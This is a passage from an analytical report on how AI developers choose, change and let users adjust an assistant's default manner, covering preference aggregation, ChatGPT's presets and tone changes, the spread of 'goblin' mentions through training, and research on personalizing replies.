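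The result also depends on decisions that may look purely technical. Many developers label each pair of replies with only the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, which counts how many direct contests a reply wins. Frequent compliments would come first under that rule. They would also come first if the company left plain replies out of the data, since 55 per cent of raters prefer frequent compliments to occasional ones. Raters can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If that 55 per cent pretended to like occasional compliments least, the Borda count for that option would fall to 45 per cent, and frequent compliments would win.

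Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the reply. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained models without data on which question each rater had answered, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. In one version of the method, the figure was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data contained a conflict that was not recorded in the labels.

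A developer can then score replies cautiously by using the low end of each range. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With cautious scoring, another version of the new model did so for 13 per cent, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model).

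Cautious scoring would favor leaving compliments out if a sizable minority hated them. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proof means that comparisons alone are not a reliable measure of how much that minority suffers. Zhang and colleagues tested similar models and found them only moderately good at telling pairs that divided people from pairs on which people agreed. The method is therefore better suited to finding replies that need a closer look than to setting the default by itself.

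### Training for the group that loses most

A developer can try to keep any one group from being served too badly, instead of pooling everyone's choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. At each step of training, it finds the group the assistant currently serves worst and improves the assistant's replies for that group.

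Researchers tested max-min training on Tulu2-7B, a small language model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters with different tastes. When two groups of raters were the same size, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. After ordinary training on the uneven data, assistants beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5 and 60 per cent.

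The majority lost nothing here, but this may be because the two groups' wishes were partly compatible. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80 per cent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A review can be both, whereas a reply can't both include and omit a compliment. In the invented case, if a share q of replies include compliments, each person who likes them loses 1 − q on average and each person who dislikes them loses 5q. Max-min training would equalize these losses by putting compliments in one reply in six, so everyone would lose about 0.83 units. The total loss would be 83, compared with 60 if the assistant gave no compliments. Because the method ignores the size of the groups, it would choose the same rate if only four people disliked compliments instead of 40.

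*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible approach, in which a developer maximizes average satisfaction but limits how much any person or group may lose. Max-min is a special case. If nobody in the example may lose more than 0.9 units on average, the assistant should give compliments in one reply in ten, for a total loss of 74. The company still has to measure how strongly people feel and choose the limit, but it makes that choice openly.

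All these methods give the model the same manner with every user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that a single model may be preferable when truth or safety matters more than individual taste, but that reason hardly applies to how often a model compliments people.

A simpler option for a company that has already chosen its default is to build its training pairs so that both replies contain a compliment or neither does, which gives the reward model less chance to learn a preference for praise. The company should then count how often compliments appear after each stage of training, since the model may still pick up the habit from something that usually accompanies praise, such as enthusiasm.

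### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Once people are used to a default, changing it can upset them even if the new one would have suited them equally well from the start. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. After protests, it restored the older model for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

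On 29 January 2026, after adding presets and controls for warmth, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's notes on the GPT-5 launch, only people on paid plans had the menu for picking a model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had a choice. A daily count also misses occasional users. If everyone who still liked GPT-4o used it one day a week, the daily figure would include only about a seventh of them.

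People who chose GPT-4o may not always have received its replies. From October 2025, OpenAI had GPT-5 Instant reply in conversations that showed signs of acute distress if the user had selected a model that, like GPT-4o, doesn't reason at length before answering. Some people who valued GPT-4o for emotional support may have stopped using it for that reason.

Still, even 2 per cent of paying users is a small minority, and a company can't run every old model forever. OpenAI could have learned more by measuring and reporting how many subscribers who had used GPT-4o regularly before August went back to it when they had both models. For every 100 million daily ChatGPT users, 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people.

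### Attachment to an old default

Research on AI companions helps explain why a small group can react so strongly. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how users reacted when Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play. Many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the loss and think less of the new version. In related experiments, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend.

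Replika's users had signed up for a relationship, and the company removed something they did with the companion as well as changing its tone. Most people who ask an assistant about spices probably feel nothing comparable. But a general assistant can become a companion for some of its users even if the company didn't intend it, and those users will experience a change of tone differently from other users.

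Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) analyzes 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the protest campaign over GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that losing the ability to choose was an important reason individual complaints grew into a collective protest. The posts show why people protested but not how common their motives were.

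Someone who would have been content with a plain assistant in their first week may be miserable if a warm assistant they have used for a year becomes plain. A company will miss this harm if it asks only new users what they like.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner since GPT-5. The table draws on OpenAI's model notes, its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) and *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The last two rows come from Keverenge's *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (2026).

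| Date | Model | Change in manner |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emoji |
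| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers |
| Late November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Hardly any use of people's names |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 | A fix to restore names |

Up to August, OpenAI announced a change to ChatGPT's manner every five or six weeks on average. Several changes removed habits that few people would defend, such as teasers. Warmth is harder to get right. Within three months, OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer, then more conversational, then more measured. The announcements describe what OpenAI intended but not how much the replies changed or who liked the result, so they can't show whether the company was alternating between styles or approaching a good level of warmth.

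OpenAI more clearly went too far when it changed how often ChatGPT used people's names. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every response, and OpenAI instructed the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, users had other complaints. One reported that ChatGPT had not used their name in six conversations, although it knew the name. It called another user by generic pet names, although it remembered the nickname they preferred. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI then announced a fix and wrote that "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

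According to Keverenge, ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions not to use their names unless they explicitly asked it to. Chatbots are unreliable about their own instructions, but this fits Bleuel's statement that OpenAI had asked "the previous model" to use names less. The company may have kept the instruction when it changed models, and GPT-6.2 may have followed it more strictly than its predecessor did. If so, that is a reason to retest old instructions with each new model.

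An instruction to do something "less often" also doesn't specify how much less. "Use the person's name at most once in a conversation" would have been easier to check.

### How to change a default

A company that wants its model to use names less often can test several levels at once and count complaints about both too much and too little name use. In this hypothetical test, the company assigns 10,000 randomly chosen users to each level.

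| Use of names | Complaints of "too often" | Complaints of "too rarely" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 300 | 10 | 310 |
| Half | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| A quarter | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| None | 10 | 250 | 260 |

If the company looked only at the complaint it was trying to fix, it would stop using names altogether. The total is lowest at a quarter of the current level, but the difference between 130 and 150 could easily be due to chance. Half is the better choice for now because it changes less for people used to hearing their names. The company can cut further if "too often" complaints remain common.

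Small changes to a trait can still add up to a lot of disruption. If a new tone spares users 10 units of annoyance a month but causes 40 units while they get used to it, it takes four months to offset the initial annoyance. If the company changes the trait again after six weeks, the first change never makes up for the annoyance it caused. It therefore makes sense to group small changes to a trait and then leave it alone for a while.

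A company also needs to tell users when it changes a default, at least for traits it knows to be divisive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from mid-August to the end of October 2026 describe new stickers and a Snake game but do not mention the use of users' names. Anyone who noticed a change in how ChatGPT addressed them had no easy way to tell whether it was deliberate or a bug. A sentence about it in the notes would have helped, as would a link to the setting, if there was one.

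When retiring whole models, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o's final retirement, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for its reasoning model o3. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep using GPT-5.3 Instant for three months.

Such an overlap gives people time to adjust and lets the company compare the versions among people who have tried both. To make the comparison fair, the company should include free users and randomly vary which version people get first, since many will stay with whichever one they are given. An overlap between models does not cover changes made to a model under the same name. OpenAI altered GPT-5.2 Instant's tone twice this way, so someone who preferred the January version could not select it in March.

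Before starting, the company should write down what would make it stop or go back. For names, it might decide to restore the previous level if complaints of "too rarely" exceed 100 per 10,000 users after two weeks, and to stop cutting once the two kinds of complaint are about equal.

The rule should also specify when the company will check the results. If the company checks ten times during a test and acts on the first difference that passes the usual threshold for significance, then when there is no real difference it will wrongly find one about 19 per cent of the time instead of 5. It can avoid this by checking once, on a date set in advance, or by using a stricter threshold for each check. It should act sooner on severe problems. For example, if it finds its assistant encouraging someone to stop taking their medication, it shouldn't wait two weeks to restore the old version.

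## Offering the trait as a setting

Whatever default a company chooses, some users will get a trait they dislike or lack one they want. In the invented case, leaving compliments out disappoints 60 users in 100, and a setting would let them turn compliments on. The company can offer users a box for written instructions, a menu of presets (named bundles of traits, such as "Friendly" or "Efficient"), or a control for compliments alone.

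### What each kind of setting asks of users

Written instructions can describe almost any manner, but users have to be able to say what they want. When Google (2026) let people save instructions for Gemini, its assistant, in Google Docs, its examples included "Always respond in bullet points" and "Use a concise and professional tone for all my documents." Someone who knows only that the assistant annoys them would struggle to write anything that specific. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit on ChatGPT's custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying users, which helps people with a lot to ask for but not those who can't say what bothers them.

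The model also has to keep following the instruction. To promote GPT-5.1, OpenAI published an example chat in which a user asks the model to always respond with six words. GPT-5 agreed in six words but then wrote several sentences about Japan, while GPT-5.1 Instant kept to six words throughout. OpenAI chose the example, so it can't show how often either model lapses, but it does show that GPT-5 could fail to keep following a clear instruction.

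Users can choose a preset with one click and no writing, but they get all its traits together. OpenAI describes its Candid preset as "Direct and encouraging", and its sample of Candid's advice before a big presentation ends with "You've got this." A user who picks Candid to avoid pep talks will still get some. Because names are a poor guide, OpenAI's help page shows how each preset might respond to the same nine requests. Even the default, which OpenAI calls clear and neutral, responds to one request for a game with "Nice—one-file space romp coming right up."

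A control for a single trait avoids bundling it with others. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. More and Less are relative to the default, so if OpenAI makes the default cooler, someone who had already chosen Less warmth may find the replies colder than they wanted.

All these settings can reach the model as text placed before the conversation. OpenAI has published part of the system prompt behind one preset, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the single-trait controls probably work as an extension of custom instructions. A user who selects Friendly, turns emoji down and writes an instruction about length would then give the model three sets of directions to reconcile with any saved memories about the user. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious replies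 can weaken or override a preset's style. Presets aren't meant to affect the text or code ChatGPT writes at a user's request, so someone who selects Friendly should still get plain code.

### ChatGPT's presets and controls

OpenAI introduced presets on the day it launched GPT-5, and it has revised them several times since.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Added four presets: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd |
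| 7 November 2025 | Made changes to personality settings apply to existing chats as well as new ones |
| 12 November 2025 | Renamed Listener "Friendly" and Robot "Efficient", and added Professional, Candid and Quirky |
| 19 December 2025 | Added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists |
| 17 March 2026 | Withdrew Nerdy (formerly Nerd) and moved its users to the default |

Offering a warm preset did not settle how warm OpenAI's default should be. Someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth in August 2025 could have chosen Listener, a preset OpenAI described as warm and laid-back. But eight days after launching the presets, the company made the default itself warmer, with small acknowledgments such as "Good question" and "Great start". It reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests.

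Until November, a change of preset applied only to new conversations, so a user who selected Listener halfway through a chat would have seen no difference and might have concluded that the preset didn't work. The new names were also an improvement, since "Efficient" describes the replies better than "Robot" does.

OpenAI said it based the November presets on how people naturally steer the model. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* quoted Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, as writing that with more than 800 million users, "we're well past the point of one-size-fits-all". OpenAI also began a limited experiment with controls for single traits, including conciseness. The four controls it released in December did not include conciseness. Engadget reported that some users were already complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2 at the time.

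By September 2026, users could choose the default or one of six presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. With four controls that each have three positions, there are 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, not counting written instructions. None of the controls is for praise. Someone like Caddy, who dislikes compliments, can turn down warmth or enthusiasm, but she might lose some kindness she wanted to keep. She can also write her own instruction about compliments.

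### What other companies offer

Anthropic once had a similar menu. *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* introduced Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles, and let users create their own by uploading a sample of writing they liked. The company has since decided to remove those three and turn users' own styles into skills, which are reusable instructions that Claude can load when needed. According to *Styles are moving to skills*, users would enable the new skill and then type a command such as "/concise-pirate-style" to apply it. They can instead describe the manner they want in their general instructions, which apply to every conversation.

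The migrated skills are off until users enable them, so people who had set up a style may get Claude's usual manner instead. OpenAI did much the same to people who had chosen Nerdy. Both companies already knew something about what these users wanted. OpenAI could have moved Nerdy's users to Quirky, which is also playful, or asked them to pick a replacement.

Google relies largely on users to describe in their own words how they want Gemini to behave. The Gemini app accepts personal instructions, and *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced that the instructions introduced in Docs now also worked in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides, so users don't have to repeat a preference in each app. Google also offers Gems, customized versions of Gemini that *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* presents mainly as a way to handle repetitive tasks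 or get expertise in a subject. A Gem changes Gemini's manner only in conversations with that Gem.

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Human-centered AI* (2025) introduced "real talk", an optional conversation style for its Copilot assistant that challenges users' assumptions "with care". By March 2026, Microsoft had dropped the separate style and decided to build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026). The article said Microsoft should bring the style back. An optional style is an easy way to try out a trait, but the people who turn it on are those most likely to enjoy it. Even if 90 per cent of them like being challenged, the company still knows little about how everyone else would react.

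LatestLY's *Grok Web New Update* reports that users of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, can choose Formal, Socratic, Concise or Custom, where they write their own instructions. Grok also has companions with animated avatars and distinct personalities. Coursera's *What Is Grok* compares Grok with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and lists adjustable traits only for ChatGPT.

### Why low use can hide demand

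Companies publish little about how many people use these settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives one of the few figures, reporting that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses. The share of users may be different. If Nerdy's users each received twice as many responses as everyone else, they were only about 1.3 per cent of users, though that would still be about 10 million people out of 800 million.

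Neither percentage shows how many people would have liked Nerdy. A preset's use depends on three things:

share who use it = share who would want it × share of those who know it exists × share of those who then select it.

If everyone who wanted the Nerdy preset knew about it and selected it, 2.5 per cent use would mean that 2.5 per cent of users wanted it. But if only a fifth of the people who wanted it knew about it, and only half of those selected it, then 25 per cent of users wanted it (0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025). A company that knew only the usage figure could not tell these cases apart, and in the second it would be wrong to withdraw the preset for lack of interest.

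Nobody has published figures that settle how many people know about ChatGPT's presets. TechRadar's headline *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* suggests that the writer thought few readers had tried them, but this is weak evidence. Use can also overstate demand, since some people select a preset out of curiosity and never get round to changing it back.

A company can learn more by telling a random group of users about the preset and comparing them with a group it doesn't tell. Suppose that 15 per cent of the users who are told turn on the preset, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others, and that most of those users still have it on a month later. Then much of the demand came from people who hadn't known about the setting. If use among those told instead falls from 15 per cent to 3 within the month, the people who tried it were mostly curious.

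Since GPT-5.1, ChatGPT has also been able to offer to update a user's preferences when they ask for a certain tone. This should help people who ask for a warmer reply without knowing that a warmth control exists, but it does nothing for people who never mention tone.

High use of a setting is easier to interpret than low use. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default permissions for people newly connecting their medical records and other health data to ChatGPT. It explained that more than 70 per cent of people using the feature had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. Lack of awareness of the option can't explain such a high figure, though the way OpenAI presented the choice may have influenced it.

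### How a preset spread goblins to everyone

The Nerdy setting also affected people who had never selected it. It was the main source of the unprompted mentions of goblins that OpenAI later had to suppress in Codex.

OpenAI first noticed the rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was especially worried.

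The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and OpenAI looked at where goblins were appearing. The Nerdy preset produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The preset's system prompt included instructions to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explained some of this. But the prompt didn't mention goblins, and it couldn't explain why they had become more common from one model to the next.

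OpenAI traced the cause to its training, which had pushed models toward high-scoring replies, with one of the scores meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used Codex to compare replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy score tended to favor replies with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. This percentage shows how consistent the bias was, but not how large.

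OpenAI applied the Nerdy score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Suppose goblins appear in 1 reply in 100 with the prompt and 1 in 10,000 without it. If training triples both rates, goblins are still 100 times more common with the prompt, but people who never chose Nerdy see three times as many as before. This is roughly what would happen if training had made the model more likely to use creature metaphors in general, instead of teaching it to use them only when asked to be nerdy. The prompt and the training score are separate, but all of ChatGPT's presets run on the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

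OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data. Developers often collect a model's own replies and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If some of those replies mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its replies may be used to train the model after that. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

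OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March, and goblins then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the score that favored them and filtered training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI therefore added the instruction against goblins in Codex and published a command that removes it, so users comfortable with a command line can opt in to the goblins.

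The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. Something else in training could have made creature words more common both with and without the prompt. OpenAI could have checked by training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy score and counting how often it mentioned goblins, but its post-mortem doesn't report such a test. Still, the Nerdy score stood out among the rewards OpenAI examined, and it explains why mentions of goblins were so concentrated in one preset.

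Goblins were mostly harmless, and some people liked them, but the same process could spread a more divisive trait. Suppose a company trains an Encouraging preset that produces 25 of every 1,000 replies, and the training doubles the share of replies that contain a compliment, both in the preset and outside it. In the preset, the share rises from 40 to 80 per cent, which adds 10 compliments. In the other 975 replies, it rises from 5 to 10 per cent, which adds about 49. People who had never asked for compliments would receive nearly five times as many of the new ones as people who had.

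### Checking for leaks

A company that trains a model for a preset should measure how often the trait appears with and without the preset at regular points during training. If it checks only replies with the preset on, the training will seem to be working well even if the trait is also becoming more common without it. The company should decide beforehand how large an increase it will tolerate without the preset, and stop or change the training if the increase exceeds that limit.

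Detecting a change in a common trait doesn't take many replies. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliments from 5 to 10 per cent of default replies, the company needs about 430 replies from the model before training and another 430 after. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 reply in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 before training and another 235,000 after. This is one reason ordinary testing can miss a rare verbal habit that reaches a great many people once the model is in use.

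Nobody would have thought in advance to count mentions of goblins, so a company can compare how often the model uses every word before and after training, and have someone read through the words whose use has risen fastest. Many of these will be false alarms. Word counts will also miss changes such as a more patronizing tone, so people still need to read some of the default replies.

The company should also label each reply it generates with the settings that were on. It can then keep replies written under a preset out of the data it uses to train the default. This is safer than searching for suspicious words, because it also excludes habits that nobody has noticed yet. Word filters also discard good examples, including most of those that mention frogs. But labels only prevent the trait from spreading through reused data. Training for the preset can still change the weights it shares with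 the default, so the company may also need to train on ordinary requests with the preset off and lower the score of replies that still show the trait.

Finally, a control should change only the trait it is named after. OpenAI says that choosing "Less" warmth should leave a reply just as long and complete. Its own examples, which give job interview tips, show how hard this is. Both versions are 26 words long, but the warmer one uses ten of them for reassurance and gives only three tips, while the cooler one gives five, including researching the company and confirming the logistics. OpenAI wrote or chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how ChatGPT usually behaves, but a user who turned up the warmth would reasonably expect the same advice.

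To test this, a company can send the same requests with a control at each position and measure everything that should stay the same, including length, the number of separate recommendations and whether the answer is correct. Correctness is included because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Warmth and enthusiasm need particular attention because a control for one could easily change the other. A company can't closely examine all 567 combinations of preset and controls, but it can test a random sample and the combinations users choose most often.

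### Prompting or training

A company can avoid most of these risks by creating the trait with a prompt alone, which leaves the shared weights unchanged. The company can also see exactly what it asked for by reading the prompt. This is harder with a training score, which can favor things the company didn't intend, such as mentions of goblins.

Prompts are less dependable, though. OpenAI used system instructions to build ChatGPT's study mode, which asks students questions to guide them toward an answer. When it launched the mode in July 2025, OpenAI warned that its behavior could be inconsistent between conversations. OpenAI chose this method to learn from users what worked best, and planned to train the behavior into its main models afterwards. Starting with a prompt makes sense for a personality trait too, because a prompt is easier to change than a trained behavior if users complain.

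Training can make a trait steadier, especially in long conversations or when the user's other instructions conflict with it. But mistakes also last longer. GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI had withdrawn the preset that encouraged it. A company could limit the damage by training a small additional set of weights for each preset and loading it only for users who select that preset. This would leave the default's weights unchanged, although replies written under the preset could still get into later training data.

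A company can also train the model to follow style instructions in general, so that it can handle a new preset without special training. This would improve how well the model follows written instructions and single-trait controls too. The approach isn't automatically safe, because the Nerdy score was part of OpenAI's training for following personality instructions. The score used in training has to reward a reply for matching whatever the user asked for, including no jokes at all, and the company has to check that the score doesn't favor particular words.

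A prompt may well be enough to make the model give compliments. When a user turns the setting on, the company could add a sentence to the prompt such as "When the user has done something well, begin with one short, specific compliment." It could then measure how often the model follows this instruction in the first reply and in the fiftieth. If the model reliably gives compliments when it should and not otherwise, the company has no reason to train it to do so.

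## Inferring what each user wants

Someone who dislikes compliments may never find the setting that removes them, but a few weeks of their ordinary chats may contain plenty of evidence of this preference. A personalization system collects such evidence, tries to estimate the user's taste from it and adjusts its replies. The user needs some way to correct the system's mistakes.

### What the system can learn from

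*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) separates explicit feedback, such as ratings, corrections and stated preferences, from implicit feedback, such as how people edit a model's text. Any of these can mislead a company about whether a user wants a trait like praise.

| Signal | Example | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Skip the praise." | The user may want that only for this task. |
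| Rating | A thumbs-up for a reply that opens with a compliment | The user may have liked the answer. |
| Edit | Deleting a cheerful opening from a drafted email | The email may be for a stern client. |
| Stored fact | The user is a nurse. | Nurses have different tastes. |

Models also make mistakes when they turn conversations into stored facts. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list lasting facts and preferences from people's real chatbot conversations and from artificial ones written for research. Three people then checked 1,983 items and judged an additional 22 per cent of those from real conversations to be problematic.

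More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations, such as recording that someone "is learning French" because of a single translation request. In another 16 per cent, the model treated the content of a task as information about the user, such as recording that one person had five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. A system could just as easily record that someone likes praise because they once said thank you for it after a bad day.

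Many of these mistakes can be fixed. In a small trial of 250 items, a second model flagged unsupported claims and sent them back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58 per cent to over 90.

### Estimating a taste

An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score regardless of who will read it. A user-specific reward model can give the same reply different scores for different users. One common form is

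score(user, reply) = q(reply) + w₁ × f₁(reply) + w₂ × f₂(reply) + …

Here q is the part of the score that is the same for everyone, such as credit for a correct answer. Each f measures how far the reply goes in one direction, such as praise or length. All users share these directions, and only the weights, w, differ from user to user.

Suppose a compliment raises f₁ by 1. If a user's weight for praise is 0.8, the compliment adds 0.8 to the reply's score, and the formula that converts scores into choices predicts that the user will pick that reply 69 per cent of the time. For a user whose weight is −1.2, the prediction is 23 per cent.

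The company can learn the directions from all its users' choices together, so it needs to estimate only a few weights for each new user. A handful of choices still gives a poor estimate. For someone without strong feelings, the typical error in a weight after n choices is about 2/√n, which is 1.2 after three choices and 0.2 after 100. A sensible system therefore starts each new user with the average weights and adjusts them as the user makes more choices.

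A simpler method assumes that every user belongs to one of a few hidden types. Say half of users like compliments and choose the complimentary reply 70 per cent of the time, while the other half dislike compliments and choose it 30 per cent of the time. The system starts with a 50 per cent chance that a new user likes compliments, or odds of 1 to 1. Each choice of a compliment multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. After three such choices, the odds are

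2.33³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

which is a chance of about 93 per cent. If the user had picked the compliment twice and the plain reply once, the chance would be 70 per cent. In the invented case, where compliments are worth giving only above 83 per cent, the first user would get them and the second would not.

The result depends on which types of user the company assumes. If a third of users like compliments, a third dislike them and a third choose at random, there is only a 69 per cent chance that a user who chooses a compliment three times likes them. Otherwise, the user most likely doesn't care, in which case a compliment does no harm.

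Thumbs-up ratings are far weaker evidence than direct choices. Suppose every reply contains a compliment, and people who like compliments give a thumbs-up to 3 per cent of replies, compared with 2.5 per cent for people who dislike them. Starting from even odds, the system would need an average of about 3,300 replies to reach 83 per cent confidence that a user likes compliments, but only two direct choices.

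### Changing the reply

Once it has an estimate, the system can add a note to the model's instructions, such as "This user prefers replies without praise." It can also have the model write several replies and send the one that scores highest for that user, or load a small set of extra weights trained for that person. Gârbacea notes that extra weights can change a model's behavior more deeply than a note can, and that existing software can serve thousands of these sets from one graphics processor. Notes have to compress a long history into a few lines, and they mostly affect surface behavior. A note should usually be enough to control opening compliments, since they are surface behavior.

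The model must also decide which stored facts matter to a request, and current models use too many. Zhang, Liu and August paired users' attributes with 41 requests, giving 3,969 combinations, and asked whether each attribute should affect the reply in any way. Three people each marked around 20 per cent as relevant, while five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 40 to 60 per cent. The researchers had removed users with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes for a request, so the share of attributes that are relevant in everyday use is probably below 20 per cent.

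The AI judges agreed with one another more than the people did, which could give a company false confidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.60 with one another, the people 0.43 with one another, and the models only 0.30 with the people. Training a small model on people's judgments raised the share of its selected attributes that most of the people had also selected from 27 to 61 per cent. Before training, it had considered a user's creativity relevant to a simple factual question.

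Choosing the right facts does not guarantee a better reply. In the last part of the study, the five models wrote replies using only attributes that most of the people had judged relevant. People rated 54.6 per cent of the personalized replies as tied with or worse than generic ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with personalization than without, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse.

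Several AI judges also gave higher marks to replies that mentioned what the assistant knew about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The people had little preference either way. A company that relied on such judges could end up training its assistant to keep announcing what it remembers.

However, the three people were rating replies meant for somebody else. They could tell whether a reply suited a written description, but the actual user might have liked it more or found it more intrusive.

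### Asking before adapting

If a model knows little about a user, it can ask. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did this. They created 100 artificial users and gave each one preferences that depended on the task, such as how much jargon or empathy they wanted. They combined these users with problems from ten existing tests in subjects including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning to make 10,000 scenarios.

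Each model answered under three conditions: when it knew nothing about the user, when it could ask questions over up to five turns, and when it had the full list of preferences. AI graders scored how well each explanation matched what the user wanted. On the resulting scale, 0 means asking questions was no better than a generic answer, and 100 means it was as good as knowing the preferences from the start.

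Li and colleagues report 210 average scores, one for each model on each test. Of these, 61 (29 per cent) were below zero, meaning that asking questions and adapting to the answers had made the match worse. The best score was only 40. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more questions generally did better. But when Li and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, the match still got worse on mathematics and science problems and improved on social ones.

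Adapting also made models less accurate. They answered 65.2 per cent of problems correctly with no information about the user, 61.8 per cent when given the user's preferences and 60.1 per cent when they had to get them by questioning the user. Some of these preferences affected the reasoning itself, for instance by ruling out advanced calculus for a beginner, so leaving out a compliment should reduce accuracy much less.

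The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well produce better questions. The artificial users are a more lasting limitation because they answered every question truthfully and gave no other information, whereas real people ignore questions, change the subject or get annoyed. A company can still conclude from the study that asking one well-chosen question about a trait known to be divisive is much better than giving the model a vague instruction to find out what the user wants.

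### Should models learn individual preferences?

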